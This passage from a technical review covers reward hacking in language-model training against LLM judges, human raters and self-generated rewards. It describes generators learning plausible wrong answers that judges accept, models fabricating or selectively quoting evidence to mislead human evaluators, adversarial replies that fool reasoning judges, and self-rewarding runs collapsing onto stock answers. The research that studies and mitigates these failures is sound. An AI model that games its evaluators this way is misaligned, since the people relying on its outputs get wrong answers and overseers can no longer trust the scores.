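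In a control, Zhou kept the algorithm and the data but rewarded exact matches with the true answer. The gap moved by less than one point, and accuracy rose by three points. This result links the inflated pass rate to the judge's reward. The small rise in accuracy also shows that there was little to gain, so the flat accuracy in the main experiment is less striking than the rise in the pass rate.

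Wang found the same pattern with frozen judges and without suppressing reasoning. Wang used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 models against judges that saw no answer key. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points, while the judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. With true answers as the reward, the larger model gained 5.4 points. The smaller one gained 2.2, too little to distinguish from chance, so its flat accuracy cannot be attributed to the judges.

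Training against a weak judge could also sharply reduce accuracy. With a judge of about one billion parameters, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the judge came to accept every answer. The resulting 98-point gap between acceptance and accuracy is far above the 67-point maximum that the starting accuracy would suggest. Zhou uses starting accuracy to forecast the worst case, which works only if accuracy does not fall during training.

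### Why judges make the same mistakes

Other judges might catch errors that one judge consistently misses. Zhou gave the wrong answers from the main experiment to judges that were not used in training. The table shows the percentage of these answers that each judge accepted, in the run where the effect was weakest.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (used in training) | 65.1 | 90.6 |
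| Qwen3 8B | 58.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

Every judge, including those from other developers, accepted more of the errors after training. Requiring judges from three model families to agree still let 55% of the errors through, and 65% on average over three runs.

Zhou explains this with a shared sense of plausibility. Let $s$ measure how plausible a wrong answer looks, and let $q_i(s)$ be the chance that judge $i$ accepts it. If every $q_i$ rises with $s$, and the judges' verdicts are otherwise independent, then

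$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\prod_i q_i(s)\Big] \;\geq\; \prod_i \mathbb{E}_s\big[q_i(s)\big]$$

The left side is the rate at which all the judges accept a wrong answer, and the right side is what that rate would be if their errors were unrelated. Suppose half the wrong answers look plausible and each judge accepts them 90% of the time, while the other half look clumsy and each judge accepts them 10% of the time. Each judge's false-positive rate is then 50%. Three judges with unrelated errors would all accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but these three all accept 36.5%. If training then makes every wrong answer plausible, they all accept 73%.

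A majority vote would do worse, at 97%. Zhou proves that the problem affects every voting rule in which an extra vote to accept can never turn acceptance into rejection. As wrong answers become more plausible, each judge becomes more likely to accept them, so a vote under any such rule is also more likely to accept them.

The figures in the table suggest that shared errors are only part of the explanation. Before training, multiplying the three judges' separate rates gives 24%, but the ensemble's actual rate was 44%, so shared errors nearly doubled it. After training, the product is 47% and shared errors add only eight points, so the ensemble failed mainly because each judge had become so easy to convince.

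Using the ensemble as the reward made matters worse. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share that a fourth judge outside the ensemble accepted rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change. The generator had to produce errors that all three judges accepted, and other judges apparently accepted such errors as well.

Judges also share errors on text that nobody has optimised against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

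$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as its best member. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Established methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Some of the items are ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

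Choosing more accurate judges may not make them more diverse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors overlap more when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. Using a different kind of judge does not guarantee different mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors between LLM judges and specialised decision models. Shared training data, overly literal reading and a reluctance to award top marks could each contribute, but the data cannot separate their effects.

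A stronger judge helps somewhat. In Wang's experiments with the smaller generator, Qwen2.5 judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters ended up accepting 99%, 86% and 47% of wrong answers. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 16% at the start, so its rate still roughly tripled.

### When convincing errors take over

Zhou deliberately created the exposed conditions by suppressing the model's reasoning, which lowered its accuracy on a familiar task and left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. The table shows how the gap changed when accuracy was higher.

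| Setting | Starting accuracy | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, variants of GSM8K, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 |

In the third setting, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training. The gap was small because the model made few errors, and the judge did little to keep it small. A developer who used the same judge on harder problems could expect a much larger gap.

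Low accuracy can also arise naturally. On recent programming problems, with reasoning allowed, Qwen3-1.7B wrote correct programs about 30% of the time but approved its own work 27.5 points more often than that. Zhou then applied best-of-N selection with no training. As N increased from 1 to 16, the gap between approval and correctness grew from 20 to 59 points (counted slightly differently), while the share of selected programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

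The outcome is uncertain even in exposed conditions. When Zhou repeated the main experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, three of five runs showed the inflated pass rate. The other two did not, and Zhou found no difference in starting conditions that explained why.

Under GRPO, an accepted error can take over more easily on hard prompts, because it may be the only rewarded reply in its group. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) planted various stock replies in a small model and trained it against seven judges. The judges' weaknesses led to exploitation only on hard prompts. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the first reply to take over was the one with the highest product of the generator's production rate and the judge's acceptance rate. The acceptance rate alone identified that reply in only six of those runs.

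That product helps explain why convincing errors don't have to build up slowly. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, stock replies made up 19 of 174,760 samples when none were planted. In Zhou's main experiment, wrong answers that the judge accepted already made up 51% of all answers before training began.

Accepted errors can also do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 tasks, basing the reward on either the original tests, about three per task, or roughly a hundred generated tests per task. The original tests let many programs pass that failed the larger set, and 48% of those rewarded programs contained real bugs. Yet on new tasks, the model trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower than the other, and the difference was below 0.75 points according to the statistical analysis. The share of rewarded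 errors did not grow during the 400 training steps, and the model already wrote the same wrong programs before training.

The difference from Zhou's result may come from how much the evaluator's errors have in common across tasks. A missing test for one task rewards a particular bug in that task, and learning the bug does not help with the next task. An LLM judge that responds to plausibility rewards the same qualities on every prompt, so the generator can learn them once and use them everywhere. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the two kinds of evaluator at equal error rates.

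### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's judge, Qwen3-4B, solved 93% of the problems when it worked without seeing the generator's answer. But when it was shown an answer, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones, even when told to recompute the solution and reject anything doubtful.

The fix was to have the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the generator's. The judge could still see the generator's answer, but that answer was accepted only if it exactly matched the one the judge had written. On 128 questions, the false-positive rate fell to 1.2%. Hiding the generator's answer gave about the same rate on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers. With a Llama judge that wrote its own answer first, the false-positive rate was 3.5%.

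A short argument shows why this should work. A judge that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

$$f \leq 1 - (\text{the judge's own accuracy on those problems})$$

For a judge that is right 93% of the time and answers independently, the limit is 7%. A rate of 71.9% is about ten times that, so the judge Zhou told to recompute cannot have been answering independently.

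The two conditions differ in more than the order of steps. One judge scored answers, while the other solved the problem without seeing the answer, and an exact match determined its verdict. In the Gemma experiment, the second judge also had its reasoning mode on and could use up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the first, so some of the improvement may come from having more room to reason.

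Zhou also tried a reward in which the judge solved each problem independently, without seeing the answer. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, before or after training. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, so in this experiment the reward prevented the inflation but didn't teach the model to solve more problems.

The method needs a judge that can do the task. The generator, with its reasoning suppressed, answered 21% of questions correctly, while the same model as judge could solve 93%, so the judge's answers were almost an answer key. The judges were less reliable on the programming problems. There, committing to an answer first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap at N = 16 from 38 to 23 points but increased the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's gap from 59 to 64. A judge that wrongly answers that muscle turns into fat would commit to that answer and approve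 a generator that gives the same one.

The method also needs an answer that can be matched, and two good essays on the same subject will not be identical. Zhou leaves such tasks to future work. A looser version of the idea is to have a judge write an explanation before giving a score. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports that this change raised a code-quality judge's exact agreement with reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%, after four attempts to improve its instructions had failed. With its original instructions, the judge had reached 46.3%, so the gain over that starting point was three of the study's 54 code directories. Most of the reference scores came from a stronger model.

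### Open-ended tasks and reasoning judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons at length is harder to fool when there is no known correct answer to compare replies with. They used general requests to a chat assistant. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the reference judge and scored replies from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others first reasoned in the manner of the reference judge. The researchers then used each of these smaller judges to train three small generators.

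Training against judges that did not reason led to ordinary reward hacking. The scores these judges gave rose to the maximum, while the reference judge's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the decline, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. Neither did a KL penalty or detailed grading criteria that the reference judge wrote for each request.

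With reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores kept rising too, slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the generators had learned adversarial replies that won high scores from the judges without giving users what they asked for. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to target these replies, without success.

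The replies also scored well with a judge that had no role in the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the replies of one trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a baseline model's about 90% of the time, which placed the Llama model above several much stronger models. The two Qwen generators did not do as well there, so transfer this strong is not guaranteed.

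Agreement with the reference judge on fixed replies did not predict what would happen in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge slightly more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but training against the two judges produced very different results. Training against reasoning judges that had not learned from the reference judge's own reasoning again led to ordinary reward hacking. Copying that reasoning may also have copied the reference judge's blind spots, so that whatever fooled the small judge also fooled the reference judge.

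Unlike with Zhou's tidy wrong solutions, a person reading these replies would see at once that they were useless. But many developers check for reward hacking with a stronger judge held back for testing, and that judge would have rated these replies a success.

### People as the evaluators

Researchers raised the same concern about human evaluators before most of this work on LLM judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed correctness.

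People also became worse at catching errors. On the reading questions, their false-positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model trained for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on general preferences. On the programming tasks, it rose by 18 percentage points. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to try.

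Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of normal training practice. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The generator received a passage cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. About a third of the programming prompts were also incomplete.

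A rerun of one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model, used a newer generator, step-by-step reasoning and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. In another run with the newer generator, the passages were shortened again and hidden from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but may not fully explain the original decline in accuracy.

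According to the ICLR Blogposts article, the original researchers consider limited information realistic for human evaluation, since people often cannot check a long source in the time they have. This partly justifies limiting the reward model's information, but it is a weaker reason to limit the generator's, because the generator had no way to find the right answer and could improve its reward only by arguing better. The original study is still evidence that a model trained under those conditions can mislead people, but it is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF does so. The critics did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether people would still accept more of the errors that remain after the corrected training.

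*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers separate evidence that approval can rise while candour falls. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's replies received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase from the baseline. In a simulated marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. The experiment measured misleading language, which can increase without an increase in wrong answers.

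## When the generator is its own evaluator

In self-rewarding training, the judge shares its parameters with the generator, so training the generator on a convincing error that the judge accepted can also make the judge worse at scoring the next round. A separate judge usually doesn't get worse after accepting an error. Developers use self-rewarding training because it needs no human labels, and because a model that improves at a task may also improve at judging it.

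Rentschler and Roberts also saw accuracy decline when models were trained against frozen evaluators, so self-judging is not the only cause of collapse. Measuring the harm from the self-judging loop therefore requires a comparison with training against a fixed judge.

### How training the answers changes the judge

Zhu and colleagues studied a common version of the loop, mostly on safety questions. In each round, the model writes five answers to each prompt and, under a separate instruction, labels each answer safe or unsafe. DPO then trains the model to prefer the answers it rated higher, and the updated model writes and judges the answers in the next round. No step trains the judging directly, so it changes only because the model uses the same parameters to write and to judge.

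Let $L_A$ be a loss that is low when the answers are good, and $L_J$ a loss that is low when the model's verdicts match those of a trusted reference judge. Their gradients are $g_A$ and $g_J$. An update that improves the answers moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_A$, where $\eta$ is the step size. For a small step, this changes the judging loss by about $-\eta\langle g_J, g_A\rangle$. The inner product $\langle g_J, g_A\rangle$ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The first proposition follows:

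$$\langle g_J, g_A\rangle > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; L_J(\theta - \eta g_A) < L_J(\theta) \quad\text{for all sufficiently small } \eta > 0$$

If the changes that improve answers also tend to improve judging, a small update towards better answers makes the model a better judge.

The second proposition replaces $g_A$ with $\tilde g_A$, the gradient that the model's own unreliable labels produce. If $\langle g_J, \tilde g_A\rangle \leq -\gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$, then

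$$L_J(\theta - \eta \tilde g_A) - L_J(\theta) \;\geq\; \eta\gamma - \tfrac{B}{2}\,\eta^2\,\|\tilde g_A\|^2$$

where $B$ limits how quickly the gradient of $L_J$ can change. The right side is positive for any step smaller than $2\gamma/(B\|\tilde g_A\|^2)$, so such an update makes the judge worse.

Wrong labels do not always make the judge worse. Suppose the correct gradient has an inner product of 0.5 with the judging gradient. If the label errors contribute −0.2, the total is 0.3 and the judge still improves, but if they contribute −0.7, the total is −0.2 and it gets worse. A self-judging model's mistakes therefore damage its judgment only when their contribution is negative and larger in size than that of the correct gradient.

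Both propositions apply to one small update and to judging on a fixed set of answers, although the next round's judge will face new ones. They do not prove that the model collapses. A proof would have to show that a worse judge produces a more corrupted gradient, round after round, which Zhu and colleagues leave to future work. When they measured the gradients in practice, the answering and judging gradients were mostly aligned, but on prompts they had manipulated to mislead the judge, the self-rewarding update often opposed the direction that would improve judging.

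### How much harm the loop adds

Zhu and colleagues ran their frozen-judge comparison at several levels of label corruption, including the one with 72.1% agreement, where the loop caused nearly all the later damage. GPT-5, the reference judge, initially accepted 89.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers. At each level, the self-judging and frozen-judge versions shared the same corrupted first update, and the researchers added no further errors. The table gives the change in answer quality in percentage points, with the first update's figures calculated by subtracting the later change from the total.

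| Labels agreeing with GPT-5 in the first round | First update | Later change, self-judging | Later change, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 76.3% agreement, the first update improved the answers, but the next two rounds of self-judging left them worse than they were before the first update. A developer who tested the model only after the first round would have concluded that the method worked.

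The loop can also reinforce good judgment. Without added errors, the model's labels agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time at the start and 91.1% after three rounds. Answer quality rose to 92.2%, compared with 91.5% with a frozen judge.

A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, collapsed without any corruption. It began with 88.6% acceptable answers, and three rounds of self-rewarding training on ordinary prompts cut that to 45.4%. Its agreement with GPT-5 fell from 71.8% to 44.4%. When the researchers corrected enough of its labels to raise the initial agreement above about 77%, the answers improved for a round or two and then levelled off.

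However, no single level of agreement separates success from failure. The larger Llama model got worse with 76.3% agreement, while Qwen-3-4B, which started at 78.5%, improved slightly on a set of science questions. Agreement is also a crude measure when most answers are good. A judge that accepted everything would have agreed with GPT-5 on 88.6% of the small model's first answers. The model's own judge agreed on only 71.8%, so it must have rejected at least 19% of the acceptable answers.

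A longer run shows the opposite error. After six rounds on manipulated prompts, only 25.6% of the larger Llama model's answers were acceptable, and its verdicts agreed with GPT-5's 27.8% of the time. It must therefore have accepted at least 63% of its bad answers, or 97% if it still accepted every good one. Zhu and colleagues likewise conclude that a collapsing model loses the ability to tell good answers from its own degenerate ones.

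### Majority votes as a reward

A model can also supply its own reward without judging any answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a model for agreeing with itself. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of problems and sample $n$ solutions to each from the current model.
2. Extract the final answers and find the most common one, $\hat a$.
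3. Give each solution $y$ a reward of 1 if its final answer is $\hat a$ and 0 otherwise.
4. Make one reinforcement learning update with these rewards.

A model's most common answer is right more often than a single sample, and the method relies on this. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 solutions per problem and tested it on competition problems it had not seen. With two of the three training sets, it essentially matched the peak accuracy of a model trained on the true answers. With each of the three sets, its peak accuracy was about double the starting model's accuracy.

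The reward measures agreement, however, and agreement can be complete whether the answer is right or wrong. If $k$ of the $n$ solutions give the most common answer, subtracting the group's average reward leaves the advantages

$$A_{\text{majority}} = 1 - \frac{k}{n}, \qquad A_{\text{other}} = -\frac{k}{n}$$

When all the solutions agree, $k = n$ and every advantage is zero, so the problem no longer changes the model. When a rare solution disagrees, training pushes the model back towards unanimity, even if that solution is correct. For example, if 31 of 32 solutions give 0 and one gives the correct answer, the correct solution gets an advantage of −0.97 and each of the others gets +0.03. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes the correct solution's advantage −5.6.

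A wrong answer only has to be the most common one to start this process. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the vote will usually reward the wrong one. The right answer then becomes rarer until it no longer appears among the samples.

A model can earn full reward by giving the same answer to every problem. In Shafayat and colleagues' run on the third training set, about 17,000 mathematics problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the problem. Accuracy collapsed in a similar way on one of the other sets when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

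Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, observed a model making this change while its reasoning was still sound. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with majority-vote rewards. In a problem about preparing a solution of sucrose in water, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed. In another, about the top speed of a wheel turning against friction, it derived the right formula, $\tau_0/k$. Both times, it then gave its final answer as 0. Every sampled response to each problem gave that same answer, so each received the full reward of 1. The vote compares only final answers, so the sound reasoning had no effect on the reward.

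The same study found that majority voting improved only the model with extra mathematical pretraining, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The other models failed, some after improving temporarily. A related method, rewarding the model for confidence in its own next words, led to collapse in every setting.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Training on majority votes often works better than the accuracy of the votes would suggest. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to each update combining many problems. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but by a first-order estimate the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

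Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority votes with the update that true answers would give on the same samples. They split the first into a part that points along the second and a part at right angles to it. Only the sideways part changes the direction of learning. Its size relative to the true update, $R$, satisfies

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,q^2\;\frac{1+(\varepsilon M-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(M-1)\,\rho_g}$$

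Here $M$ is the number of problems in the batch, $\varepsilon$ is the share with a wrong vote, and $q$ is the typical size of one problem's error relative to its true gradient. $\rho_e$ is the average alignment between different problems' errors, and $\rho_g$ is the average alignment between their true gradients.

Suppose 30% of votes are wrong, $q$ is 1 and $\rho_g$ is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$), they tend to cancel across problems, and the sideways part falls from 22% of the true update with 256 problems to 4% with 10,000. If the errors are as aligned as the true gradients, they add up in a shared direction, and the sideways part never falls below 30%, however large the batch.

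Across five models, the errors from majority voting were about as unrelated as those from a random reward. A further test compared two patterns of error at the same error rate. Flipping 20% of the true rewards at random didn't change the direction of the expected update, but flipping 20% by a rule based on reply length lowered the cosine similarity between the expected update and the true one to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. When about 31% were flipped by this rule, the similarity was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

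Updates driven by other problems can also correct a wrong majority answer. Of 66 hard test problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 training steps, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

Training with correct answers still improved the model more than training with majority votes among its own answers. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, training with votes raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 percentage points, close to the 26.2 points from training with correct answers. But it raised the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 points for correct answers. Training with votes mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it already gave most often.

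The study also ends before the stage where other runs collapsed. Wilson and colleagues followed one trained model for 20 steps. They tracked the errors over nine steps, during which the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. A stock answer such as 0 errs in the same direction on every problem, so the formula suggests that these errors would not cancel. Nobody has yet measured the gradients as a run moves from scattered errors to a stock answer.

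### What the theory guarantees

A proof that self-rewarding works might seem to rule out these failures. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a model whose reward for a reply is the log-probability it already gives that reply:

$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y\mid x)$$

A single round of training can provably fail if the model spreads its probability over many replies. Over repeated rounds, the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples.

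Their measure of a poor start is

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_t^*$ is the model's most likely reply. If the model always gives that reply half its probability, $\kappa_t$ is 2. If it gives it 1%, $\kappa_t$ is 100. In the single-round result, a model fails on a prompt if it gives its most likely reply a probability of at most one half.

The exact solution for KL-penalised training shows why repetition helps by this measure. Putting the log-probability in place of the reward gives

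$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+\beta}$$

Suppose a model gives one reply 60% of the time and another 40%. With $\beta = 1$, the first reply's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three, whether or not that reply is correct. A model that always answers 0 has a $\kappa$ of 1, the best possible value. The theory therefore explains how self-rewarding can make a model reliably give the answer it already prefers, which is useful when that answer is correct, but it does not show that self-rewarding makes the answer correct.

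Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, ask whether developers can prevent this concentration by rewarding variety. They study one problem with $n$ possible answers, where the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it. An exploration term of strength $c$ pulls the model towards giving all answers equally often. If one answer has probability $m$ and the rest share the remainder equally, the two forces balance when

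$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,m(1-m)$$

This produces three regimes. With ten possible answers, the model almost always commits to one if $c$ is below 0.1 and returns to an even spread if $c$ is above 0.278. Between those values, the outcome depends on the leading answer's initial share. At $c = 0.2$, for example, a leading answer that starts above about 24% grows until it reaches 76%, while one that starts lower loses its lead. The boundaries depend on the reward, and for majority votes in groups of 16 they are 0.363 and 0.766.

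Below the lower boundary, the answer with the highest initial probability almost always wins. More exploration can keep other answers available, but if it treats all answers alike, it cannot change their ranking and so cannot correct a wrong majority on a single problem. The model covers only one isolated problem, so it leaves out the corrections across problems that Wilson and colleagues observed.

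Hwang and Hwang also tested a bonus for rare answers on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the most common initial answer was wrong on half of them. By step 200, 66 to 79% of the eligible problems had collapsed onto one answer without the bonus, compared with at most 1.9% with it. A correct answer appeared among 32 samples on 71.0% of problems with the bonus and 56.1% without it, but a single sample was correct 36.5% of the time with the bonus and 48.1% without it.

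The preserved answers help only if something can pick out the right one. When a separate reward model chose among 32 new samples, it picked a correct answer on 56.9% of problems for the model trained with the bonus, 52.6% for the model trained without it, and 60.3% for the untrained model. On this deliberately difficult set, training therefore lowered accuracy under this selection method, and the bonus only reduced the loss.

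### What separates improvement from collapse

Self-reward is most likely to help when the model's preferred answers are usually correct and its errors differ between problems. If the model judges its own answers, its verdicts must also be reliable on the answers it currently writes and stay reliable as those answers change. Even then, training has to stop before the model finds a single answer that is rewarded on every problem. Shafayat and colleagues propose using a few known answers to choose the stopping point.

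Earlier training affects the first of these conditions. Llama-3.2-3B gained nothing from majority voting until Rahman and colleagues trained it on 43,500 mathematics problems with worked reasoning. It gained more when they trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the problems. Training on the same problems without the reasoning did not help, even after the extra text.

Their experiments with wrong labels suggest that a high error rate is less dangerous when the labels are fixed. They replaced some true answers with the model's most common wrong answer to the same problem. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of labels replaced. These wrong labels varied between problems but stayed fixed as the model changed, whereas majority votes change with the model. The comparison is loose, because the runs with fixed labels lasted 496 updates and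 the example of a model answering 0 came from step 846. Wrong labels also did more harm with Llama models and on less familiar tasks, where results worsened once half the labels were wrong.

### Freezing or slowing the judge

The simplest fix is to keep a copy of the starting model as the judge. With this fixed judge, Llama-3.1-8B gave acceptable answers to 87.7% of manipulated prompts after three rounds, compared with 74.5% when it judged itself. But the developer has to keep a second copy of the model, and the fixed judge cannot improve. On ordinary prompts, its agreement with GPT-5 stayed at 84.8%, while the self-judging model's rose to 91.1%.

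Freezing the judge can also make its labels less useful. Wilson and colleagues found that majority votes from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current model, but reproduced far less of the update that true answers would give. A frozen judge also keeps its weaknesses, which a generator can still exploit.

A slowly updated judge is a compromise. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, use a second copy of the model, called a teacher, to supply the majority answer. After each step, the teacher's parameters become a weighted average of their old values and the generator's:

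$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow w\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{generator}}$$

The weight $w$ rises during training, so the teacher follows the generator quickly at first and then more slowly. Under the published formula, $w$ reaches 1 at the end of the schedule, and the teacher stops changing. A sudden shift in the generator's answers therefore does not immediately change the labels. The method reuses the reference model that the KL penalty already requires, but that model must now write its own group of solutions to every problem.

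### Comparing answers to rephrased questions

Zhang and colleagues also tried a fix that changes the questions. They pair each question with a rephrased version that has the same answer, and use the majority answer to each version as the label for the other. An answer that depends on one wording then receives less reward, because it must match the majority answer to the other wording. A third method combines the rephrased questions with the slow teacher.

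The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base, in percent, after training on a standard set of mathematics problems. AMC and AIME are mathematics competitions.

| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Rephrased questions | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
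| Slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |

All three repairs beat plain majority voting on the first three tests but fell below it on AIME, the hardest. That year's AIME had only 30 problems, so the differences there may be noise. Across their experiments, Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 3.31% over other self-rewarding methods. They also report that training stayed stable with their method but often collapsed with the others.

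Rephrasing makes collapse harder to reach but doesn't remove the incentive for it. A model that answers 0 to every question, including rephrased ones, still earns full reward. Similarly, if the slow teacher adopts the stock answer before it stops updating, it will reward that answer too. Rephrasing also requires a second version of every problem with the same correct answer, and another group of solutions for each new version.

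### Protecting the judge's verdicts during training

Zhu and colleagues leave the model as its own judge but restrict how training can change its judgments. They first choose 16 questions with answers from the starting model, called probes, which need no correct labels. For each probe they compute how strongly the model favours a positive verdict:

$$\ell_i(\theta) = \log P_\theta(\text{safe}\mid x_i,y_i) - \log P_\theta(\text{unsafe}\mid x_i,y_i)$$

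The gradients of these 16 scores show which parameter changes would move the verdicts. The method finds a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions and makes them the columns of a matrix $Q$. It then replaces each proposed update $u$ with

$$\hat u = u - \lambda\,QQ^\top u$$

The product $QQ^\top u$ is the part of the update that would change the verdicts. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the researchers remove half of this part, which halves the expected change in the probe scores, at least for small updates. They recompute the directions at the start of each round.

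On ordinary prompts, the projection raised the small Llama model's final answer quality from 45.4% to 84.4%, still below its starting value of 88.6%. CREAM, an existing method that weights training pairs by how consistently successive versions of the model rank the answers, reached 56.4%. For the three stronger models, the projection lowered answer quality by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

The next table compares the projection with a frozen judge for Llama-3.1-8B after three rounds. The model started at 89.9%.

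| Judge | Ordinary prompts | Manipulated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 92.2 | 74.5 |
| Current model with projection | 91.9 | 85.2 |
| Frozen starting model | 91.5 | 87.7 |

The ranking changed with Qwen-2.5-7B. On manipulated prompts, it scored 81.7% with the projection and 79.4% with a frozen judge. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may not be reliable. A control on the Llama model that removed randomly chosen directions scored 79.9% on manipulated prompts, which suggests the choice of directions matters.

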